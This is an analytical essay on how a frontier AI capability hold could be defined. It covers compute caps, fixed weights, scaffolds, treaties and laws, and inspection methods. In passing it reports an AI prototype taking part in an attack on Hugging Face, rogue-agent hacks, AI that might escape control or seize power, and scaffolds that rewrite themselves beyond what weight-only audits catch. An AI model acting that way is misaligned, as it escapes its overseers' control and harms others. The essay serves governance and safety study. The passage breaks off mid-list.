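# What Exactly Is Frozen in a Frontier Capability Hold

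## What a capability hold is and which parts of an AI system it could fix

A frontier capability hold is a period in which developers keep the most capable AI systems from becoming more capable, while people continue to use existing systems. Its supporters mainly want those systems used for alignment research, the effort to make AI behave as its makers and users intend. A hold is milder than a shutdown, which would end both the development and the use of AI. It is stricter than most of what the industry came to call "pacing" during 2026. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction, whereas a hold prevents them from appearing for as long as it lasts.

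Interest in slowing AI development has grown quickly. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that deliberate pacing would need. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower capability gains so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) still described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

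AI companies have nonetheless paused different parts of their work. After an unreleased research prototype took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted that one model (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic stopped training its unreleased models for several weeks, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). On November 30 Anthropic announced another delay, of at least six weeks, which *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) described as a chance to improve security and alignment. This delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, while the company's other research and development continues, according to *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (EconoTimes, 2026).

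How much a hold delays dangerous capabilities depends heavily on what it stops. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project (2026) reports modelling a six-week pretraining delay while other research continued. It delayed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

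### Why hold capability partway

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on his own account, has set out the reasoning in a series of essays. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) starts from a deliberately simple model in which every developer has a "capability frontier", the most powerful AI it has built so far, and a "safety range", the most powerful AI it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety research widens the range, and risk evaluation works out where the frontier and the range lie. Carlsmith calls the ability to steer or stop development when safety requires it "capability restraint". A hold is one form of capability restraint, a term that covers one company's caution, limits on chips or money, agreements between rivals, laws, and even boycotts.

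The value of a pause depends on who can do safety work during it. Carlsmith argues in a later essay on restraint that human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, so a pause that relied on them alone might have to be very long. AI systems could do far more work in the same time. For this reason, Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* proposes a "sweet spot", a band of capability in which AI systems can radically speed up safety work but cannot disempower humanity, given the precautions around them. Stopping below this band forgoes most of the AI labour, while above it safety depends on AI systems choosing not to take power when they could.

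Carlsmith does not treat this argument as decisive. Early restraint might make later restraint easier, because governments and companies would have had practice. A plan to advance as fast as possible and stop at the last moment deserves suspicion. The safe band may also not exist, if any system able to transform alignment research could already escape control. Or it may be so narrow that development passes through it almost at once, or people may fail to get useful work out of the systems while they are in it. A hold helps only with the problem of development passing through the band too quickly. It cannot create a safe band where none exists, and it is mostly wasted if nobody can get good research out of the models during it.

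About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would abolish both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on which of the two one counts. Carlsmith thinks that would be easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, counting only the interests of people now alive, concludes that a delay of a few years at most is worthwhile. Both calculations assume that the hold works, and both depend on how fast the risk falls, which depends on how much good research gets done in the meantime.

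Leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted a treaty to halt the advance towards superintelligence, doubt that people at today's level of intelligence can solve alignment, so they would use the time to enhance human intelligence. Lifland expects that many years of slowdown are necessary even with AI helping. If they are right, a hold would have to last far longer than the year or two that companies might tolerate, and small leaks would have time to add up.

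The simple model also draws capability as a single line, as Carlsmith acknowledges, whereas real systems are strong at some things and weak at others. A rule cannot freeze "capability" directly, so it has to fix something more definite, and there are several candidates.

### From pretraining to a measured score

Take one model and follow it from its first training run to a published test result.

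The developer begins with a network whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are random. In pretraining the network predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) across an enormous body of text, and each error shifts the weights a little. For a network that uses all its weights on every token, the cost in floating-point operations, or FLOP, is close to

training FLOP ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens.

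A network of 200 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Using more compute usually produces a more capable model. But developers also find better data, network designs and training recipes, so the same FLOP can produce a more capable model. This is called algorithmic progress, and it is one of Carlsmith's main worries about long pauses. He uses one estimate that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stops, a group with a tenth of its compute would catch up after a little over three halvings, or just over two years. A group with a hundredth of the compute would take about four and a half years. Carlsmith expects progress to slow if a pause cuts research, though AI systems doing the research could speed it up again.

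Pretraining produces a model that can continue almost any text but is awkward to use. Post-training covers all later changes to the weights. Developers fine-tune the model on worked examples, then give it tasks such as programming problems with automatic checks, and adjust the weights to favour the outputs that scored well. They can repeat this from the same pretrained base, so a company could release a series of steadily better models without a second pretraining run.

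An AI system can still improve after its model's weights stop changing, for example through a better scaffold. A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, prompts and repeated attempts. It lets a model asked to repair a program open the files, run the program, read the error message and try again, instead of writing the correction blind.

Inference compute, the compute spent on running the model, matters too. A model can reason for longer before it answers, or make many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a reliable checker can recognise a success, then *k* attempts solve the problem with probability

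1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.1, at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeds about 88% of the time. Repeated attempts can therefore improve results without any change to the model's weights, though the gains are often smaller in practice because attempts tend to fail for related reasons and many research questions have no reliable checker.

Finally, a hold could fix the system's test score. Testers choose the questions, instructions, tools and budget, and a better choice can raise the score of an unaltered system. In that case, the system already had the ability and the testers have only now found it. Scores can also rise because test questions leaked into the training data, but such a rise is little evidence of ability on other tasks. It therefore helps to distinguish a raw score from elicited capability, which is the best performance that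 competent testers can get from a model with a stated budget of effort, tools and compute.

### One copy and many copies

The discussion so far concerns how well one system performs. Research labour, by contrast, is the total research work that AI systems supply. It depends on how many copies are running, how fast they work, and how good their work is. A trained model is a file, so more chips can run more copies of it without further training.

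A hold could use this difference by fixing the quality of each copy and letting the number and speed of copies grow. OpenAI's former superalignment team had a similar idea. Carlsmith quotes its goal of a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", which the team would then scale up with vast amounts of compute. In AI 2040: Plan A, an AI Futures Project scenario summarised in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), billions of AIs work on alignment while capabilities are paused at the level of top human experts. This approach is attractive because the abilities people fear most, such as escaping a secure data centre, depend heavily on each system's quality, while much useful research consists of experiments and checks that can be divided among many competent workers.

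Freezing quality can slow safety research. Normally, safety research makes it possible to use more capable AI safely, and the more capable AI then does better safety research. Carlsmith notes that this feedback stalls to the extent that capability stops rising. Running more copies of the AI may not make up for this if solving the alignment problem takes an idea that none of them can produce. A hold meant to support automated research also has to leave enough inference compute to run it, so a rule that shut down most data centres would defeat the purpose.

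Running more copies of an AI model can produce a more capable system as well as more research labour. A thousand copies working on a thousand separate problems add labour. If the same thousand work on one problem and a checker picks the best answer, they form a more capable system, even though the chips and weights are the same. Any large growth in labour therefore brings some capability creep, a gradual rise in what AI systems can do while the letter of a hold is kept. The copies could also do research on building better AI, which is what a hold is supposed to stop.

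### Six things a hold could fix

Under each of the following definitions, a hold fixes a different part of this process. The definitions can be combined, but considering them separately makes it easier to see where each one fails.

| Definition | What it fixes | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | The weights of existing frontier models | Scaffolds, inference compute, number and speed of copies |
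| Cap on pretraining compute | The FLOP a developer may spend on the first training stage of one model | Algorithmic progress, post-training, scaffolds, inference compute, copies |
| Cap on post-training | The amount or kind of later training that a model may receive | Pretraining, better post-training methods within the cap, scaffolds, inference compute, copies |
| Benchmark ceiling | The highest score any model may reach on a stated test or index | Abilities outside the test, methods of training, copies |
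| Ceiling on elicited capability | The best performance testers can draw out with a stated budget | Ability that appears only with more effort or better techniques, methods of training, copies |
| Limit on using new models to build newer ones | The use of recent models in AI research and development | Research by people and older models, growth in training compute, all other uses of new models |

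Weights, pretraining compute and post-training are inputs, so an inspector with enough access could, in principle, check them without assessing the model's capabilities. But developers can still improve whatever an input rule doesn't cover. In *We're not ready*, Holden Karnofsky warns about temporary bans on large training runs that allow post-training, algorithms and hardware to keep improving. When such a ban ends, developers could use all the accumulated improvements at once, and progress might be much faster than if there had been no ban.

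The two ceilings are closer to what people worry about, but they depend on tests. Those tests have to be run on a model that already exists, so a developer may exceed a ceiling before anyone finds out. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, considers a similar scheme, in which developers pause together after one of them discovers that a model has sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

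A limit on using AI to build AI is meant to slow progress. Lifland welcomes a mild version proposed by Amodei, under which developers could not use a significantly more capable model to help improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. To turn this into a hold, a regulator would have to make the wait indefinite and find a way to restrain human researchers too.

Two tests apply to every definition. The first is room for research labour, meaning how far the number, speed and quality of AI workers can still grow under the rule. The second is exposure to capability creep, meaning the routes by which the most capable systems can improve while everyone complies. A total shutdown prevents creep entirely but leaves no AI labour. A cap on pretraining compute alone leaves plenty of labour and several open routes for creep.

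### Whose level, and which models

A definition must also specify whether each company stays at its own level or whether laggards may catch up with the leader. Freezing everyone in place preserves the leader's advantage, which gives the others a reason to refuse or cheat, and it requires a separate baseline for every developer. If laggards may catch up, the frontier stays fixed but more companies reach it, which could add research labour. Large training runs would also continue, and inspectors would have to distinguish runs that will match the frontier from runs that will exceed it. The stakes are higher between countries. Carlsmith worries that restraint could cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states, and doubts that a leading country would readily share the secrets that let others verify its work or catch up.

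Rules that start to apply at release would not cover models that the public never sees. OpenAI said that the prototype in the Hugging Face incident was one of these, built only for internal research and never intended for release, according to Fortune. A US executive order of mid-2026 moves toward oversight before release. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) describes a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Amodei's November proposals would go further and let the government block internal training and deployment as well, a power that Lifland supports.

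Internal models matter to a hold because companies can use them for AI research long before any customer gets access. They also complicate the choice of starting level. If the hold starts at the level of the best public model, a company with a stronger internal model must shut off access to it, as OpenAI did with its prototype, and alignment researchers lose what may be their best assistant. Starting at the level of the best internal model lets researchers keep it, but outsiders then have to learn what each company has built before they can say what level they are freezing.

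## How treaties, laws and proposals word the freeze

Proposals for a pause rarely rely on only one of the six definitions. Most start with a limit on training compute, which inspectors can count, and add rules on research, hardware or capability to cover what that limit misses. The first prominent call for a pause, however, set no numerical limit.

### "More powerful than GPT-4"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's best public model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories did not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. They said they did not want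 a pause on AI development in general.

*Pause Giant AI Experiments: An Open Letter* (2023) did not define "more powerful". Soon afterwards, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested using the total compute in a training run as a proxy, so that a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but gave no figure. It also described the target as models "larger than GPT-4", though a smaller model can be more powerful than a larger one if its developer trains it better. OpenAI had published neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute, so other companies would have had to guess where the limit lay.

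Read literally, the wording also covered improvements to GPT-4 itself. If OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 until it was clearly better, the company would have trained a system more powerful than GPT-4, even though the fine-tuning would have added very little compute.

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) later tried to define the phrase. Its proposal covers any model that has more than 10¹² parameters (another name for weights), is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, or is expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Developers may train such a model only if they can guarantee its safety. The condition on capabilities would cover a small, efficient model that falls below both numerical thresholds, but somebody has to predict the model's capabilities before training begins, and the proposal does not specify who or how. As a longer-term measure, separate from the pause itself, PauseAI suggests limiting the publication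 of better training algorithms and of "runtime" innovations, which can improve existing models without retraining.

Holden Karnofsky, who warned against partial bans, described a much broader pause in 2023. If everyone shared Karnofsky's view of the risks, the world would stop all investment in and work on

- general improvements in AI beyond the state of the art, including through larger models
- more of the hardware most useful for large training runs
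- algorithmic innovations that could contribute significantly to such improvements.

Work on narrow applications would continue, though Karnofsky doubts that policy could draw that line perfectly.

This list blocks more of the ways capabilities can creep up than a compute limit does. It also restricts research labour, because the chips that train models can run them too. Without new chips, the number of AI workers could grow only if developers used existing chips more efficiently. Karnofsky still thought, with very low confidence, that a US moratorium on training above a compute threshold would probably be good, even if it left hardware and algorithms alone. This assumed that the moratorium had broad public support and was meant to last until scientists could bound the risks. The main benefit would be the signal it sent to other countries.

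### The MIRI draft agreement

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much more detailed text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It is a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Its purpose is to prevent superintelligence, which the draft defines by its ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues expect that the halt may need to last for decades.

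The draft defines a "training run" as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters through gradient-based or other search or learning methods. This covers pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. "Post-training" means a training run that follows a model's pretraining, or any training of a model that existed before the treaty took effect. Without the second part of this definition, a company could resume pretraining an old model and claim the higher limit for new ones.

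The limits work as follows.

| Compute used in one run | Training a new model | Further training of an existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The treaty's technical body could authorise exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as work on self-driving vehicles or medical technology. The counting rule uses the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer cannot shrink the total by using less precise arithmetic.

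These limits lie far below the frontier. The network of 200 billion weights described earlier would exceed the limit for new models 24 times over. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 existing models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit partly as a buffer against algorithmic progress. By the estimate they use, this progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. Under their treaty, existing models would remain the most capable for some time, and people could keep using them but could not retrain them heavily. New models would have a much smaller compute budget.

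For a run that needs approval, the developer must hand over the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data and estimate the FLOP in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. They also check that the code uses only whitelisted methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research. If monitoring reveals worrying abilities during the run, the technical body can order a pause.

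The proposal limits compute as a substitute for limiting capability directly, because nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before its developer has trained it. The approved runs would partly make up for this uncertainty, since tests of the resulting models would show how far algorithms had advanced despite the ban. The technical body's director-general could then lower the thresholds at once if waiting posed a security risk. After thirty days, the change would need the consent of both the United States and China.

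The draft limits each training run separately, and neither its definitions nor its article on training requires inspectors to add up successive runs on one model. A hundred runs of just under 10²² FLOP each would give an existing model almost 10²⁴ FLOP of further training without any approval, nearly ten times the limit for a single run. A strict inspector might treat the series as one process, but a treaty between rivals should not leave this to interpretation.

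Small clusters create a similar problem. The treaty requires monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to the paper, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. At that rate, they would reach the post-training limit of 10²³ in about ten weeks. Anyone with an openly released model and a cluster this size could therefore do a substantial post-training run in secret, though doing so without approval would break the treaty.

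The research ban is meant to stop algorithms from improving under a fixed compute limit. It covers research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, decentralised training that could escape monitoring, more efficient AI chips and better ways to make them. Officials would sort restricted research into a banned category and a controlled category, and monitor the controlled one. Medical diagnosis, drug discovery and other specific applications would remain unrestricted as long as the work did not advance general abilities.

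The draft is less clear about improvements made after training. Its definition of "methods used to create frontier models" excludes methods that leave a model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting, which would seem to leave scaffolds unrestricted. But the commentary on the research ban includes advances in inference algorithms among the progress the ban has to stop. A team that writes better prompts could probably continue, but one that develops a general method for combining thousands of attempts may not be allowed to. Much useful work on scaffolds lies between these cases, and the research division would have to decide whether to permit it.

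The treaty permits AI labour but does not rely on it. Chips may keep running existing models, and factories may produce more chips under supervision, although the United States and China can cap annual production. Scher and colleagues do not expect AI labour to solve alignment and consider a plan that depends on it an irresponsible gamble. They permit inference partly because they judged in August 2025 that existing AIs did not obviously seem able to advance superintelligence much through their own research. If AIs could do so, Scher and colleagues write, governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive monitoring.

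*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (May 2025) used broader wording, describing a "Halt" as a global moratorium on the development and deployment of frontier AI systems. If "deployment" included systems already in use, the hold would be close to a shutdown.

### AI 2040: Plan A

The AI Futures Project published its alternative, AI 2040: Plan A, in July 2026. The plan's rules change over time, and two of them could be called a freeze. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the United States and China first declare their computing infrastructure and stop all new training runs. Inspectors would probably enforce this by checking that chips run only inference. During this stage, weights are fixed everywhere, but people can use existing models as much as they like.

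Training resumes after a long negotiation, and companies must publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, though the plan advises against releasing frontier weights. From the early 2030s, according to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments set a "moving capabilities ceiling" and raise it simultaneously and at the same rate. AIs become more capable during this stage, so it is pacing rather than a hold. In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the ceiling, at about the level of top human experts, and put AIs to work on alignment.

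The news outlet Semafor reported that the group wanted a temporary pause of frontier AI research, which describes the opening stage of Plan A better than the years that follow. Somebody who supports "the pause in Plan A" could mean either a halt to all training at the current level or a much later stop at a much higher level.

The later hold would still allow a very large increase in research labour. In their summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, Rodriguez and Cox describe AIs that are cheaper and faster than human experts and whose population doubles once or twice a year. Over five years, the population would grow 32-fold to about 1,000-fold while the quality of each AI stayed the same. The two governments would need a definition of "top human expert" that still worked when the AIs cooperated in very large teams.

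Readers of the plan disagree about whether it does enough to slow algorithmic progress. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that researchers could discover a far more efficient learning method and that the plan would then require them to publish it. Another replied that the plan includes significant attempts to slow such progress. Kokotajlo said that restricting what researchers may tell one another would have some benefits but would also make it harder for the public to assess AI risks. He was open to stricter rules if political support appeared. A contributor to the project preferred instead to let algorithms keep improving but slow them through tight limits on the supply of compute, which the contributor thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

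The paper compares Plan A with a full stop, which it calls Plan S. It argues that Plan S is better if the agreement is stable and more capable AIs would bring more danger than help. In its view, Plan A is better if the agreement is fragile and developers can scale up safely, because AI will have contributed more to safety research by the time the agreement collapses.

The case for leaning towards Plan A over Plan S is that even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within a decade and set off another race. One estimate gives an international slowdown a 35 to 40% chance of collapsing or losing much of its effect within five years. Plan A estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips, and that a covert project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build ever better AIs. A hold that lasted several decades would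 give such a project time to succeed.

Still, the two plans are similar. The authors' preferred version of Plan S also starts by stopping frontier AIs from becoming more capable, then allows them to improve again after several years of planning. One of the authors told a commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan S "might even be better". The plans differ mainly in the capability level at which they would hold. Plan S would hold near the current frontier, where the AIs are less dangerous and less useful.

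### Setting the limit by breakout time

A proposal from September 2026 sets the limit in units of time. It borrows the idea of breakout time from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which was meant to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, breakout time would be how long a skilled, well-resourced team needs to get from permitted capabilities to gravely dangerous ones, which the proposal defines as fully autonomous self-improvement and the ability to carry out biological attacks on people, for example with new viruses.

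The reasoning is that AI models help to build their successors, so moving from 80% to 100% of the way to a dangerous capability may take less time than moving from 60% to 80%. A model that is harmless in itself can still bring a rogue developer too close to that capability for inspectors to react in time. MIRI could largely set this possibility aside in August 2025.

The proposed minimum breakout time is an estimated two to three years, so that the true time is at least one year even if the estimate is badly wrong. At the pace of September 2026, however, the proposal's author expected full self-improvement within one to two years, so the permitted level would have to be below the existing frontier. The author's instinct was that companies should destroy the weights of at least GPT-6 and the 5.1 versions of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. Openly released models, which were six to eight months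 behind the frontier, limit how far any such rollback could go because nobody can recall every copy.

Regulators could also lengthen the breakout time by reducing the number of chips any developer may hold. In the proposal's example, allowing GPT-6 with *N* chips might be about as safe as allowing the older Fable 5.0 with 2*N*. The limits would change with circumstances. If somebody leaked a method that made algorithms 20% more efficient, the authority could withdraw the best permitted model and return to its predecessor. If a rogue developer released a model above the limit, the authority could reduce everyone's chip limit instead.

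In principle, this definition covers every way capabilities could creep upward. A better scaffold, a new training method and a larger cluster all count to the extent that they shorten the breakout time. But it requires a harder forecast than the one the MIRI paper considers impossible. Regulators would have to predict both what a model could do and how quickly an unknown team could build it, with methods that might not exist yet.

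The rule also hinders automated research, since an AI that is very good at machine learning research can both help with alignment and shorten the breakout time. Alignment teams could lose a model mid-project because of a leak elsewhere. Governments might be reluctant to order a valuable model destroyed each time this happened, and companies would have good reason to dispute the estimate.

### When a changed model counts as a new one

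A ban on new frontier models requires a way to tell a new model from an updated one. The EU's AI Act and California's law already deal with this problem for purposes other than a freeze, and legislators could easily borrow their definitions.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) define a single model broadly. Its lifecycle begins with the large pretraining run and includes everything that the original developer, or somebody acting for it, later does to the model, before and after release. The Commission chose this reading because developers compress models, merge their weights and train one model on another's outputs, which makes the boundary between models hard to draw.

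According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. This threshold never applies to the original developer, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a note on the guidelines by the law firm Orrick.

This makes sense for regulation, because the original developer already has duties for the whole life of the model, but it would leave a large loophole in a hold. If a treaty banned "new models" and used the European definition, a company could post-train its existing model without limit, and the result would legally be the same model. An outside company's limit would be one third of the original training compute. For a 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP training run, that is 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 80 times what the MIRI draft allows for post-training.

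Two other parts of the European text would cause problems if a hold copied them. The strictest duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that models above 10²⁵ FLOP have them. But the European Commission expects the level to change as capabilities increase, so a ceiling in these words would rise with the frontier. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before they put them on the market. A hold with this exclusion could miss the internal systems that matter most for AI research.

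One European rule would transfer well to a freeze. Developers must estimate a model's total training compute before the large run begins, which they can do because they allocate the compute in advance. If they expect to cross the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If the estimate is below the threshold, they must keep tracking the total throughout the model's life.

California's SB 53, a 2025 transparency law for frontier developers, also adds up training across stages. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. Counting this way would close the MIRI draft's gap for repeated small runs. The law also requires a public report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, but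 does not define how much modification is substantial.

To compare these texts, suppose a model took 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and someone now gives it another 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning, about 4% of the original amount.

| Text | Result |
|---|---|
| PauseAI's definition | Prohibited unless the developer can guarantee safety, because the model is above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| MIRI draft | Prohibited, at ten times the post-training limit |
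| Plan A, opening stage | Prohibited, like all training |
| EU guidelines, original developer | Still the same model, with a higher compute total |
| EU guidelines, another company | Far below one third, so no provider's duties |
| SB 53 | A total of 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, below the law's threshold |

The 2023 letter and the breakout-time proposal give no definite answer. Under both, the result would depend on how much better the model became.

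The SAFE AI Act, a US discussion draft from late 2026, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. A growth limit of zero would amount to a hold. Officials would need an agreed measure of capability to enforce any such limit.

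### Effective compute in company policies

AI companies similarly had to decide in their safety policies how much a model may change before it needs new safety tests. Several first set this threshold in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for algorithmic progress. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 called for tests after every fourfold increase. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 used a doubling, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024 aimed for tests at every sixfold increase.

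If a developer doubles its training compute and also adopts methods that halve the compute needed for a given result, its effective compute rises fourfold, while its plain FLOP count only doubles. These figures only triggered tests, but a hold could use them as caps. The permitted FLOP would then fall automatically as algorithms improved, which would address one of the main weaknesses of an ordinary compute limit.

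Improvements in training methods are hard to convert into an equivalent amount of compute. A new method may help a great deal with programming and very little with biology, so there may be no single figure for it. Improvements that come after training, such as better tools, do not fit the measure well either. Anthropic and Google DeepMind partly covered these by planning further tests for every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

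Later policies rely more on judgement. OpenAI dropped the doubling in April 2025. Its revised framework applies to new frontier models, to agents that substantially advance the capability frontier even if the company uses them only internally, and to smaller updates that bring unexpectedly large gains. Anthropic kept the fourfold figure in its October 2024 revision as one sign that a model had become notably more capable, then reorganised its policy in 2026 around regular risk reports. This flexibility suits a company deciding when to test its own models, but two governments that distrust each other would find it much harder to agree on what counts as a substantial advance.

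## Fixed weights: experiments that improve a model without retraining it

If governments cannot agree on what counts as a substantial advance, they could adopt the strictest freeze, which forbids developers to change a frontier model's weights or train a new one. The opening stage of Plan A would work roughly this way. Research labour could still grow a great deal, because companies could run existing models on all the chips they now use for training. Capability could also grow, since several teams have made AI systems much better without changing their weights.

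### What an inspector can check

An inspector could start by taking a cryptographic fingerprint of each model. A hash function converts the file of weights into a short string of characters, and changing even one weight produces a different string. The inspector records the string when the hold begins, recomputes it later and compares the two, without keeping a copy of the weights.

A matching fingerprint shows only that the registered file is intact. To check whether the company's chips run that file, the inspector could repeat a random sample of logged requests with the registered weights and compare the outputs. The fingerprint also has to cover any adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without changing the original file. Some harmless changes would fail the check. For example, companies often round weights to fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run,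 which changes the fingerprint even though no training has taken place. Finding a secret training run elsewhere requires other tools, such as the chip monitoring in the MIRI draft.

None of these checks covers the scaffold. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, write that a coding agent can improve while in use in three ways: by searching for longer within a fixed setup, updating its weights as it works, or rewriting its own scaffold. An inspector who looks only at the weights will catch only the weight updates. They argue that company safety policies have a similar gap because the policies mostly schedule new assessments around training, so a scaffold rewritten between assessments may go unexamined.

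### Why repeated attempts help

A language model normally picks each token partly at random, so it can attempt the same problem many times and give different answers. If a program can check the answers, only one of them has to be right.

Repeated attempts can make up for a low success rate. By the formula given earlier, a model that solves a task 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 independent attempts (1 − 0.95^50). If the system stops at its first success or after 50 attempts, it makes about 18 attempts on average.

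This only works if the model has a 5% chance on the task in question. When 5% is an average over many tasks, the chance can vary from task to task. If the model has a 10% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest, 50 attempts at each will solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% overall.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of repeated attempts on models that are now old and weak. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real faults in open-source software, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt each and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43%. At about 0.7 cents per attempt, 250 attempts at every fault would cost roughly $540. Five attempts per fault cost $10.80 in total and fixed 29.6%, whereas one attempt per fault with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and fixed 26.7%.

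The 56% somewhat overstates how well the method would work in practice. Brown and colleagues counted a fault as fixed if any attempt passed the benchmark's own tests, and a programmer facing a new fault often has no such tests yet.

Further gains also require many more attempts. For several models, the share of problems solved at least once rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in attempts. Gemma-2B, a very small model, went from solving 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems to solving 7.1%, but needed 10,000 attempts per problem. The Pythia models solved none of the same problems in 10,000 attempts.

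### When nobody can check the answer

Repeated sampling helps much less without a reliable checker. On a set of mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer to 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts per problem and to 98.4% with 10,000. To choose which answer to submit, Brown and colleagues tried taking the most common answer and using a second model to score the candidates. The best of these methods chose a correct answer for 40.5% of the problems with 100 attempts and only 41.4% with 10,000.

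Voting fails when one wrong answer is more common than the right one. If 5% of attempts give the right answer and 20% give the same wrong one, more attempts make the wrong answer more likely to win. Voting among different agents may not help either if they share weaknesses. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues pooled 30 agents built on two Claude models and found 23 of 55 programming tasks on which most of the agents failed, so a majority vote would have failed on those tasks too.

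An imperfect checker also limits how much repeated attempts can help, a problem that *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines for software tests and AI judges. Suppose the model is right 5% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 50 right answers and 48 wrong ones pass, so an accepted answer is right only about half the time. Making 10,000 attempts doesn't change that proportion.

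Some alignment research can be checked reliably. For example, if experimenters plant sabotage in a set of programs, they can count how often a monitoring system finds it. But nobody has a reliable way to check whether a model that behaves well in tests would still behave well once it had the chance to seize power. A thousand copies of the frozen model could each write an argument about this, and people would have to read the arguments themselves or trust another copy to judge them.

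Companies may be able to build better checkers during the hold. When Brown and colleagues read 105 of the model's correct solutions to simpler mathematics problems, they found sound reasoning in more than 90% of them, so a good checker could have used the reasoning to help recognize correct answers. A ban that covers only new frontier models would also let a company train a small model as the checker. The company could then get better results from its frozen model through new training that the rule allows.

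### Scaffolds that rewrite themselves

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite the scaffold, which repeated sampling leaves unchanged. They started with a simple agent that could run commands and edit files, then ran 80 rounds of the following process.

1. The system picks an earlier version of the agent, favouring versions with high scores and few descendants.
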